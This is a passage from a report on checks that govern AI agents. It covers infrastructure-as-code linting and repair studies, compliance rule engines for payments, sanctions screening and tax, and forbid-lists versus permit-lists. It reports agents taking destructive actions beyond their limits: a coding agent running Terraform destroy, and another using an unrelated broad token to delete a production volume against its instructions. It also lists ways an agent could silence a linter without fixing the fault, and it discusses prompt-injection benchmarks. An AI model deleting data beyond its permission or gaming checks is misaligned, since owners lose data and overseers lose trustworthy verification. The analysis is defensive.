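Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, compared the value of different checks to a system that writes Terraform. Their system, MACOG, divides the work between several agents. One runs OPA policies and a linter, another estimates costs, and a third tries the plan in a sandbox. The outputs go back to the agents that write the code. With GPT-5, MACOG scored 74.0 out of 100 on a benchmark of Terraform tasks. Khan and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

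| Part removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | |
| Trial deployment in a sandbox | 56.9 | −17.1 |
| Security policy checks | 61.5 | −12.6 |
| Cost and capacity checks | 71.1 | −2.9 |

The trial deployment mattered most, which fits the result from Zhang and colleagues. However, the table comparing MACOG with simpler methods includes the same 74.0, and its caption calls the scores "placeholder values". The caption may be left over from a draft and the scores final, but I wouldn't rely on them until someone replicates them. The benchmark tasks also involve creating new infrastructure, so they don't test whether a check would stop an agent from deleting something.

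### Writing policies and fixing files

Romeo and colleagues tested ARPACCINO, an agent that works with the policy engine OPA. The agent takes a policy in plain English, writes it as a Rego rule and sends the rule to a human expert for approval. It then uses Terraform to compute a plan and OPA to test the plan against the rule. If the plan fails, the agent edits the Terraform file and tries again, for at most three rounds in the experiment.

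The test had only five policies, three of which required a change to the infrastructure. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3 30B wrote no valid Rego on their own, even with the documentation. With the full set of tools, GPT-4o got all five policies right and Qwen3 got four. Claude Sonnet 4 got all five right with or without tools. GPT-4o modified only one of the three files that needed changes, so a model that can write a correct policy may still be unable to make the infrastructure comply with it.

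The paper's example rule requires every virtual machine to have exactly four processor cores, but it checks only the part of the plan that holds the main configuration. Terraform lists resources from reusable modules in a separate part, so a 16-core machine defined in a module would pass. The deletion rule above avoids this problem because it checks the plan's list of changes, which includes resources from modules.

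Models also struggle to satisfy a linter's whole rule set. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, one round of feedback raised Claude Opus 4's compliance with Checkov from 8.5% to only 20.8%.

### IaC-Guard-V

Chauhan set a narrower task, which was to fix one known fault without creating another. He took 70 files from Checkov's own test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. Each file broke a different target rule. A repair counted as verified if it passed three gates:

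- Checkov could still parse the file.
- The target rule no longer appeared among the failed checks.
- No rule failed that had passed before.

He also measured the size of each edit but did not reject repairs for being large.

Three models each tried to repair every file using three methods. The plain prompt asked the model to fix the security misconfiguration without saying what it was. The structured prompt gave the rule, the affected resource and its line numbers, and required an answer in a fixed data format. The third method started with the structured prompt, then returned the gate results and Checkov's output to the model for up to two more attempts. The table shows the share of verified repairs on the 50 Terraform files.

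| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

All of these Terraform repairs had valid syntax, so a syntax check alone would have accepted them. Opus fixed 17 files on its first attempt and, after feedback, another 28 on its second and one on its third. Maverick with retries beat Opus without retries, and cost about $0.002 per verified repair, compared with $0.029 for Opus.

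The plain prompt is a somewhat unfair baseline, because it didn't tell the model which fault to fix, so the model could repair a different real weakness and still fail. Yet the structured prompt named the fault and did worse. Chauhan suggests two reasons. The model had to put the whole file into a data field, which makes formatting errors more likely, and it focused on the named resource while other resources in the file had the same fault. But on Kubernetes, where files are simpler, the structured prompt raised Maverick's repair rate from 45% to 95%, and retries raised it to 100%. Both Claude models repaired all 20 Kubernetes files with every method.

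Feedback helped most with resources exposed to the public internet, where verified repairs rose from 17% with the plain prompt to 94% with retries. Missing encryption was the easiest fault to repair, at 97% with retries, since the fix is usually one added line. In a study of 812 open-source Terraform projects, Verdet (2025) found that encryption at rest was the category of security policy developers neglected most.

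With retries, Sonnet failed on three files that it had repaired with the plain prompt, because the feedback led it to overcorrect. Checkov also kept reporting failures after good repairs to two files, because other resources in those files broke the target rule. Without those two files, Opus's rate would be 46 of 48, or 96%, although Chauhan gives 98%.

The study used Checkov both to select the faults and to check the repairs, so it can't reveal hazards that Checkov has no rule for. The test files are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

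### When the check passes and the hazard remains

The unencrypted disk shows why the second gate matters. Given the launch configuration that broke CKV_AWS_8, Sonnet left the disk unencrypted and changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false, so that new servers would no longer get a public IP address. That looks like a security improvement, and a busy reviewer might approve it. Checkov still reported the encryption failure, and with that feedback Sonnet added the encryption setting on its next attempt. A weaker test, such as whether the total number of findings had fallen, could have accepted the first repair if the linter also had a rule about public addresses.

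Even Chauhan's gates test only whether a finding has disappeared from a report. An agent could make it disappear in several ways without removing the hazard. The table lists ways inferred from how the gates work, and none of these studies measured how often agents use them.

| How the finding disappears | What remains | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a comment that tells the linter to skip the rule | The original fault | Comparing the skipped checks before and after the edit |
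| The agent deletes the faulty resource from the file | A system without a part it needs, and possibly lost data | A rule on deletions in the plan |
| The agent fixes one resource, and the check covers only that one | The same fault in other resources | A scan of the whole configuration |
| The edit stops the linter from reading part of the file | Any fault in that part | Confirming that the linter scanned every resource |

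Suppression comments allow legitimate exceptions to a rule. The company with the public image bucket can add one to that bucket and keep the rule for all the others. An engineer who adds a comment takes responsibility for the exception, but an agent told to make the linter pass can add one instead of fixing the problem. A pipeline could accept new suppressions only from people, or ignore any that the agent wrote.

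Linters can also miss problems in files they can't parse. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses Checkov, Trivy and KICS to compare 1,196 AI-generated files with 634 human-written ones. It takes its resource counts from a separate parser because the linters' output "degrades silently" when they can't parse a file. An empty report may therefore mean that the linter failed to parse the file.

Chauhan's third gate has a similar blind spot because it compares which rules fail, not individual faults. If a file already has one open port and the repair opens another, the same rule fails before and after, so the gate detects no regression. This may partly explain why at most 12% of his Terraform repairs in any condition introduced new findings, far below the share in *TerraProbe*.

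A better test checks directly that the disk is encrypted. A rule can reject any plan in which a disk's encryption setting is false or missing. Adding a comment or fixing a different setting would not satisfy this rule, but deleting the disk would, so the pipeline also needs the deletion rule. After deployment, a script can query the provider to check whether the disk is encrypted, which also covers account-level defaults.

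### A deleted production database

In early 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he wanted the new site to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his existing course platform. Claude advised against this, but he went ahead to avoid paying for a second setup.

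Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, Terraform ran without the state file that recorded the existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates (Fortune, 2026). Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude to identify the duplicates and then supplied the missing file. He expected the agent to continue cleaning up, but it ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything recorded in the state file. This wiped out both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support team helped him restore the data within about a day.

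A linter would not have helped, because the files could have been secure. The deletion rule shown earlier would have caught the command if the database had the right tag. Terraform computes a plan for "destroy" as for any other change, and that plan would have listed the database. The rule would have to run between the plan and its execution, on a system the agent couldn't bypass. If the agent kept credentials that allowed deletion, it could still run the command without the check.

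The rule would not have caught the earlier mistake, because without the state file the first plan would have contained only new resources and no deletions to flag. A plan based on missing or inaccurate state will be inaccurate too. Comparing the plan with a list of what was running in the account could have exposed the duplicates.

alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev's own account, sets out the original migration in four steps, none of which required deleting a database. Blocking database deletions would therefore have cost him little. Blocking every deletion would also have stopped the cleanup of duplicates, so for other resources it makes more sense to ask a person.

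Tom's Hardware reports that he now reviews every plan and runs destructive actions himself. He also moved the state file from his laptop to shared storage, scheduled tests of his database backups, and turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in his Amazon permissions. The Amazon protection is probably the most robust of these changes because it also applies to commands that don't go through Terraform.

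### Commands that never reach the files

An agent can also send a command directly to the provider's interface. This changes no configuration file and produces no Terraform plan, so there is nothing for a linter or plan check to analyze.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the company's entire account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database.

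Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call, with no request for confirmation. Railway stored the backups on the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. Jacobs describes a permanent loss of about three months of data, while Financial Express says the founder later confirmed a recovery.

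The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When the founder asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the instruction didn't stop the call.

Only a check that the call had to pass through could have stopped the deletion. A gate around the agent could have held any request to delete a volume until a person approved it, if the agent had no other way to reach the network. Railway could also have required confirmation or refused to delete a volume with live data on it. The simplest protection would have been a token that allowed only changes to domains. Railway would then have rejected the deletion without needing any hazard rules.

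## What can compliance rule engines decide, and what can they not?

The token in the PocketOS case did not need permission to delete anything, so the company could have withheld that permission. An agent that pays bills does need permission to pay, so someone has to decide which payments it can make. Banks and brokers use compliance rule engines for such decisions.

How much an engine can decide depends on the wording of the rule. Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers is about to send €9,000 to a freelance engineer named Abdurrahman Haddad. The company limits the agent's spending, must not pay anyone under sanctions, and wants to hold any payment that appears to be a mistake. Checking the spending limit takes only arithmetic. Checking the sanctions rule requires deciding whether Haddad's name and a name on the sanctions list belong to the same person. The engine can't apply the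 rule about mistakes until someone defines what a mistake looks like.

### Numeric limits

In 2010 the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, its market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers that access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these brokers to stop orders before they enter the market if they exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, appear to be erroneous, or are restricted for the broker or customer.

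The credit threshold covers each customer's orders "in the aggregate", according to the copy of the rule on LegalFix, so the engine has to add them up. A simple version allows an order only if

current exposure + value of open orders + value of the new order ≤ threshold

If a customer has a threshold of $1,000,000, an exposure of $700,000 and open orders worth $200,000, the engine blocks a new order for $150,000 because it would bring the total to $1,050,000. A check on the size of each order might let it through. If an agent splits the order into three of $50,000, the engine blocks the third.

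The total has to be up to date. If two agents send orders at the same moment, the engine could read the total before adding either order and let both through, even if together they exceed the limit. Sankar and colleagues' gate, described earlier, records each call it admits before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown. An engine could similarly reserve part of a spending limit before each order is sent.

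An engine can also work out a permitted amount. Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget. Their software can change a proposed spend of 70 to 40. When they ran this search on recorded refusals, it found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by the values in a call, in a median of 2 milliseconds. A smaller trade may still be useful, but paying part of an invoice usually isn't, so someone has to specify which changes preserve the user's intent.

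The rule's official text on GovInfo also requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive" control over the controls, so a customer's trading agent can't raise its own threshold. The automated laboratory described in an earlier section lacked this protection.

Some restrictions depend on what happened earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a bank that keeps its advisers and traders apart. If an advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then gives a task to a trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while the two together break that separation. An engine can detect this if it has both agents' histories and a rule that covers them jointly. The paper proposes a framework for such rules but does not test it.

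The €9,000 payment to Haddad is simple by comparison. If the agent may spend up to €10,000 per payment and €50,000 a day, and has already paid out €38,000 today, this payment brings the day's total to €47,000. The payment is within both limits, and the engine would give the same answer every time.

### Matching names against sanctions lists

Banks must not handle money for people and organisations on sanctions lists. The ban is clear, but the engine has to work out whether a customer is on one, and the same name can be spelled several ways. Most engines therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

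Nearly all of the alerts can be false. An impact assessment in the document register of the Council of the EU collected payment providers' figures on instant euro transfers between countries. Screening flagged between 0.4% and 9.4% of these transfers, and as many as 99.8% of the flags were false. Providers mostly reject flagged transfers because they can't check alerts quickly enough to keep the payments instant. A European Commission factsheet (2022) quotes the 9.4% but omits the 0.4%, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

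The Commission proposed that payment providers check their own clients against EU lists at least once a day instead of screening every transfer, according to WiredGov's *Payments*. JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* explains the resulting regulation's rules for screening instant payments. Checking clients should be more accurate than screening transfers, because a bank normally knows its client's date of birth, while a payment message rarely includes the payee's.

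A name alone is often not enough to identify a person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different national ID numbers and fathers' names. A rule-based matcher gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1 for being the same person. Across the whole dataset, the matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but only 84.5% of the pairs it matched were correct. About 77% of all pairs were true matches, so these figures imply that it wrongly matched about 61% of the rest. The records in these non-matching pairs were unusually hard to tell apart, since an earlier filter had already removed pairs with little in common.

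Language models make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 99.0 out of 100 on the same kind of pairs, against 91.3 for the matcher. Allen and Hatfield, researchers at the Federal Reserve, compared models with fuzzy matching in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (2025). The larger models they tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The test used company names and street addresses from ten countries, with variations written by GPT-4o. It left out people's names, which are harder to match because of transliteration.

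The models took about half a second per comparison, more than 10,000 times as long as fuzzy matching, which is too slow to compare every payment with every entry on a list. Allen and Hatfield cut the time by 45% by using fuzzy scores to decide the clear cases and sending only the rest to a model. Accuracy hardly changed, though they had chosen the cut-off scores by looking at the test results.

### What a date can settle and a name cannot

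A similarity score is not enough to decide Haddad's case. Suppose the sanctions list contains an Abd al-Rahman Haddad born on 3 December 1971, and the company's records say that its engineer was born on 12 March 1971. Written as numbers, the dates are 03/12 and 12/03, so someone may have swapped the day and the month.

Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested this kind of case in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*. He or she took 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists and generated 12,200 fictitious customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the lists. The screening policy lets a bank clear an alert only if the date of birth conflicts with every listed date or the name is clearly a different one. Neither a swapped day and month nor a different transliteration of a name counts as a conflict.

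The fuzzy search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, so no rule or model examined them. It found everyone whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second search that compared numerical representations of the names raised this to 74%. The most likely failure for our engineer is therefore that no alert appears.

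Huyut then used a fixed rule and three open models to decide the alerts from the fuzzy search. The rule cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

| Who decided | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, of 1,653 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 206 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 86 |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 7 |

The rule never cleared a listed person, but it could not clear an innocent customer who shared a birth date with someone of a similar name. The models could clear such customers, which saved investigators a great deal of work, but they also cleared about 2% of the listed people.

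Each model made a different kind of mistake. Most of DeepSeek's came from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Most of Gemma's came from judging variants of a name to be different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed both the name and the date correctly and then cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasons would not have noticed the error. A program could catch this kind of error by comparing the model's stated assessment with its decision.

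The table leaves out 21 listed customers because a bug had given them birth dates that conflicted with the list. When they were included, the models passed a safety test that Huyut had registered in advance, because the date rule also seemed to miss 1.8% of listed people. That was impossible by design, and Huyut traced it to the bug. Every model failed the test once those customers were removed.

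The engine can determine that Haddad's date of birth does not clear him, but it can't establish that he is the man on the list, so the payment has to wait for a person with more information, such as a place of birth or passport number. A rule that flagged only identical dates of birth would have let the payment through. In Huyut's test, that rule missed 49% of listed people because half of them had a small discrepancy in their date of birth.

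### Words that need interpretation

Even if an investigator clears Haddad, the last rule requires holding payments that appear to be a mistake. His earlier invoices were for about €900, so €9,000 could be a typing error or the bill for a bigger job.

Lawyers call terms like this open-textured, meaning that nobody has fixed in advance which cases they cover. A programmer could translate the rule as "hold any payment more than five times the supplier's average", and the engine would hold this one. With a factor of twenty, the engine would let the payment through. Both readings are plausible, and the engine can't choose between them because the verdict depends on a number that the rule does not contain.

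The company could instead write a rule that needs no interpretation. For example, it could require every invoice to match an agreed price, which the engine could check against the contract record. But the engine would then also hold honest invoices for work that nobody had priced in advance.

The market access rule depends on words that require judgment, even though it seems to consist of simple limits. Thresholds must be "appropriate", controls must be "reasonably designed", and the broker must stop orders that "appear to be erroneous". An engine will enforce a threshold of $1 million or $1 billion equally well. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises US brokers, reports examination findings of firms with no pre-trade limits and firms that could not show that their thresholds were reasonable. A program can easily check for a missing limit, but judging whether a limit is reasonable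 requires knowledge of the customer and the firm's capital.

Some of the vague terms concern AI itself. Huyut quotes an EU anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027 and lets a bank use AI in decisions such as refusing a customer only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human intervention". An engine can check that somebody clicked a button, but not whether the click was meaningful. It's also unclear whether clearing a sanctions alert counts as one of these decisions. If it does, a model that clears alerts on its own removes people from the decisions where a mistake lets through a person on a sanctions list. Huyut therefore recommends that reviewers sample cleared alerts rather than escalated ones.

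### Tax law as a program

Researchers have been turning legislation into programs since at least the 1980s. Tax is a natural test case because its rules are detailed and a return usually has one right answer. But writing the code by hand is slow, and the US tax authority's Direct File system took more than two years and $16 million to build.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compares models working alone with models that use a logic engine, on 100 invented tax cases and nine sections of the US tax code. Working alone, a model read the law and calculated the tax. In the other setup, it translated the law and the case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the engine did the calculation. If the program failed or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

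| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 with the engine | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the engine | 38 | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with the engine | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 alone, asked twice, answering only if both agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |

The engine reduced the number of wrong answers every time, but only o3 also gave more right answers. Much of the benefit came from refusing to answer. GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers and far more right ones than it did with the engine when the researchers instead asked it twice and kept only the answers that agreed.

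Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the cost of the errors, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments and $270 for each unanswered case. By this measure GPT-5 did better with the engine ($123 per return) than when asked twice ($219), because the few errors that remained after asking twice were expensive. The uncertainty on the $219 figure is larger than the figure itself, so the ranking could easily change.

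In these runs the models had to translate the law again for every case. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate it once and test the result before using it. They worked from US tax forms and turned the instructions for each line into a small function. One function limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For 2025 the cap is $40,000 for most taxpayers, and it shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A taxpayer with an income of $550,000 therefore has a cap of $25,000. The program applies this rule every time, while a model that remembers the flat $10,000 cap of earlier years may not.

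The researchers ran the functions on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free, hand-written tax program, and had the model rewrite any function that gave the wrong value. They then tested the finished program on returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which the models had not seen during this process. The table shows the share of returns with every evaluated line correct. In "general repair", the model revised its program after running it, and "line-by-line repair" is Han and colleagues' method.

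| Model | Alone | Alone, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, general repair | Program, line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

Tested programs were far more accurate than unaided models. GPT-6 alone got 83% of individual lines right but only 38% of whole returns, because one wrong line makes the whole return wrong and later lines often depend on it. General repair did as well as or better than the paper's own line-by-line repair method for all four of these models, so the paper's method was not the main reason for the gain. For GPT-5.5, however, the line-by-line method was far better, at 95% against 37.5%.

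The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Han and colleagues say they tested on 51 returns, but the percentages are consistent with 50 returns for models alone and 40 for programs, so the two groups may not have been tested on the same returns. The expected answers come from tests that Column Tax, a tax software company, uses for its own engine, so an error shared by the company's experts and its engine would count as correct.

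Both studies also avoided the hardest part of the law, which is interpreting it. The tax code in Jurayj and colleagues' test had been edited to remove ambiguity, and Han and colleagues chose forms because they need much less interpretation than statutes. The tax authority has already done that work in the instructions, and the rest falls to the taxpayer. For example, the generated program adds up gifts to charity, but the taxpayer decides whether a payment was a gift before entering it. An agent that filled in the form would have to make that decision itself, and neither test measured how well it would do so.

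### What an advertised accuracy measures

Formal guarantees have the same limit. The proof by Sankar and colleagues covers only rules already written in logic, not how useful an agent remains under their gate. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because in this setup the agent could read data but not change anything. Such a rule is easy to enforce perfectly, but it would stop an agent from making any payment, including to Haddad.

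An accuracy figure for a commercial product might therefore be the share of written rules that the product translates correctly, or the share of facts that it reads correctly from a conversation. If the figure only measures whether the verdict follows from the rules and facts, any working engine should score 100%. A company considering a product such as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks or policy layer for agents should ask which of these the figure measures, who wrote the test cases, and whether anyone outside the vendor has repeated the test. It should also ask how the test treats ambiguous cases like Haddad's, because a product can score well if they are left out.

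## What happens when a case is not in the checker's tables?

Haddad's payment was hard to judge, but the company had rules about it. Many actions match no rule, or match one that no longer holds. A checker can go wrong on these at any step, from recognising the things an action involves to computing a verdict.

A checker cannot recognise something that is missing from its catalogue. For example, an interaction checker built on DrugBank's January 2025 release cannot recognise a drug approved in 2026. Linters have the same problem with newly launched cloud services, and laboratory registries have it with newly made compounds.

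A checker can also recognise every item in an action but have no entry for the combination. Amantadine and amitriptyline are old drugs that patients with multiple sclerosis may take, often for fatigue and pain respectively. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, MediQ rated the interaction between them as severe, but Stockley's did not list it.

Sometimes the tables contain the right rule, but the checker lacks a fact required to apply it. If the patient on simvastatin gets clarithromycin from an out-of-hours clinic with separate records, the checker at her own clinic will approve her next simvastatin prescription.

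A rule can also be out of date. In January 2006 the FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury from the antibiotic telithromycin, but the drug's label did not carry the warning until June, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. Between those dates, a checker that took its rules from labels would have had no rule for this risk.

Finally, even when every step of the check works, a hazard can get through if it lies in a sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action may be permissible, but together they can leak the data.

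### What "no interaction found" means

In all of these cases, a checker that looks only for known hazards lets the action through. For two drugs, it might report something like "no interaction found". That can mean researchers tested the pair and found no problem, nobody has tested it, or the software did not recognise one of the names. Micromedex's editors leave out pairs that researchers found harmless, so those pairs give the same result as untested ones.

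Most pairs of drugs have no entry. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests interaction prediction on 1,900 approved drugs from DrugBank. DrugBank records an interaction for 565,731 of their roughly 1.8 million pairs, or 31%. The paper describes the other 1.2 million as unlabelled rather than verified to be safe.

The result also depends on which database the agent queries. Stockley's listed only 706 of the 1,684 interactions in the multiple sclerosis comparison, so an agent that queried only Stockley's would find no match for the other 978 (58%). An agent that queried only MediQ would find no match for 523 (31%).

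How reassuring a no-match result is depends on how likely the database was to have recorded an interaction if there was one. If every recorded interaction is real,

P(interaction | no record) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the share of all pairs that interact and d is the chance that a real interaction has reached the database by now. Suppose that p is 0.3, close to DrugBank's recorded share. The values of d here are invented. For two drugs that millions of people have taken together for decades, d might be 0.95, and the chance of an interaction after a no-match result is about 2%. For a drug approved last month, d might be 0.1, and the chance is about 28%. The check has told the agent almost nothing about the new drug, although the message on the screen is the same.

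### Separating "safe" from "unknown"

A checker could return "unknown" as a separate answer, along with the reason, because each reason calls for a different next step.

| Answer | When the checker returns it | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A rule applies and its condition is true | The rule's own response, such as a block |
| Safe | The checker recognised everything, no rule's condition is true, and the editors have assessed the combination | The action runs |
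| Unknown, not recognised | A name matches no entry | The agent supplies a better identifier, such as the code on the package |
| Unknown, fact missing | A rule depends on a fact that the checker could not fetch | The checker tries again or asks a person |
| Unknown, not assessed | No editor has assessed the combination | The response depends on how new the things are and how bad the harm could be |

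A checker can sometimes reach a verdict even when a fact is missing. For example, a rule might flag an order if the new drug strongly inhibits CYP3A4 and the patient takes simvastatin. If the patient's medication list fails to load, the rule is still false for azithromycin, which is not a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. For clarithromycin, which is one, the result is unknown because it depends on the missing list. Logicians call this three-valued logic. A checker that uses it stops an action for missing data only when the missing fact could change the verdict.

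Returning "safe" is harder, because it requires a second table of combinations that someone has assessed and cleared. Some sources have part of one. Lexicomp advised that no action was needed for 13 of the 107 blood thinner pairs described earlier, which is much more informative than an empty result. NOAA's chemical database has a group for substances with too little information to classify, so a program can at least report that the information is missing.

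A checker that returned "unknown" for every pair of drugs missing from its tables would do so very often. A patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs, and at DrugBank's overall rate about 31 of them would have no entry. Widely used drugs probably have more entries, but a clinician who had to review each remaining pair would soon stop reading. It seems more sensible to log unassessed pairs of long-established drugs and let them through, and to have a person review only those that involve a recent drug or a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose.

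### Forbid-lists and permit-lists

Most of the checkers in this report use a forbid-list, which blocks what it lists and lets everything else through. A permit-list does the opposite. Kaptein and colleagues write ordinary access control as a permit-list:

π(agent, action) = 0 if the action's type is in Allowed(agent), and 1 otherwise

where 0 means no violation and 1 means a violation. The formula ignores what the action contains and what the agent did before. The two designs behave differently in most of the novel cases above.

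| Novel case | Forbid-list | Permit-list |
|---|---|---|
| A drug, compound or cloud service that the list lacks | Lets it through | Refuses it |
| A new combination of listed things | Lets it through | Refuses it, if the list covers combinations |
| A missing fact | Lets the action through, unless the rule treats missing facts as a reason to stop | Refuses until the fact arrives |
| An outdated list | Misses hazards discovered since | Refuses legitimate new things, and still permits old ones that have turned out to be dangerous |
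| A harmful sequence of permitted actions | Lets it through | Lets it through |

A permit-list is safer in the first three cases, but it refuses more legitimate work. Yu and colleagues measured these refusals on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attackers hide payment instructions in files that the agent reads. One rule that NOMOS compiled allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. A forbid-list would need the account number of every possible attacker. For seven of the benchmark's nine banking attacks, the permit-list only has to check whether the user named the target.

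Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, in which a language model writes a new set of permissions for each task based on the user's request. All three conditions used the same agent model.

| | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

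One benign task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. NOMOS refuses the payment, although the user wanted it, because the payee's account number appears only in that file. Progent instead allowed some payments the user did not want. Twelve of its 16 remaining failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming an account, so the permissions written from the request could not exclude the attacker's account.

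The benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, so chance could explain the differences in work completed without an attack between NOMOS and Progent and between NOMOS and no gate. During attacks, NOMOS's lead over Progent in completed tasks was statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also tested their own product against a competitor's. Progent's developers report better figures for their automatic version on AgentDojo, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and task completion falling by 3 points.

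The rule can also allow a payment to the wrong payee if that payee is listed. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent redirected the attacker's payment to someone already in the account's history, and the rule allowed it.

Permit-lists work best when the legitimate choices are few and known. A company knows its suppliers, and a laboratory can list the reactions it has approved. A permit-list of drug pairs would be impractical, because databases such as Micromedex don't record the harmless ones. A hospital could combine the two designs by letting an agent order only drugs on an approved list and checking combinations of those drugs against a forbid-list. The agent then couldn't order a new drug until someone added it to the approved list, which would also be a good time to load the drug's interaction rules. The same design would work for cloud services, with linter rules as the forbid-list.

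### How long a hazard takes to reach the table

*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs that went on sale in the United States with labels that did not mention a serious harm. The delays in the table are calculated from those dates.

| Drug and harm | On sale | First FDA advisory | Label revised | Months from sale to advisory | Months from advisory to label |
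|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 | 21 | 5 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 | 20 | 2 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 | 30 | 3 |

For these drugs, most of the delay came before the FDA's first advisory. Loading label updates faster could have removed only the last few months. The sample is small, with three drugs from two decades ago, and the harms come from single drugs, not interactions. The study also picked drugs with a known problem, so the table can't show how often a problem goes unnoticed for longer.

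Labels can also lack interactions that researchers already know about. In *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels*, Boyce, Horn and colleagues (2013) cite a finding that 15% of labels for drugs that interact with warfarin had deficient interaction information. They also compared the labels of 20 antidepressants with NDF-RT, the public terminology described earlier. For every antidepressant, at least one NDF-RT interaction seemed to be missing from at least one product's label. Their software searched for the interacting drug's name, so it could have missed interactions that a label listed only by drug class. They call the result exploratory.

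A checker adds to this delay because an editor has to write the entry, the company has to release it, and the hospital has to load it. Neither study timed those steps or covered linters, whose developers have to write new rules whenever a cloud provider adds a service.

One simple precaution is to store the date of the last update with the table. The checker can then return "unknown" for any drug, compound or service newer than the table, where it might otherwise report that it found no problem.

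### Reasoning from classes and pathways

A checker can sometimes infer an unlisted hazard from the group a substance belongs to. NOAA's chemical tables sort chemicals into reactive groups, and drug labels name classes of medicines. A class defined too broadly can include drugs that don't pose the hazard, as happened with azithromycin.

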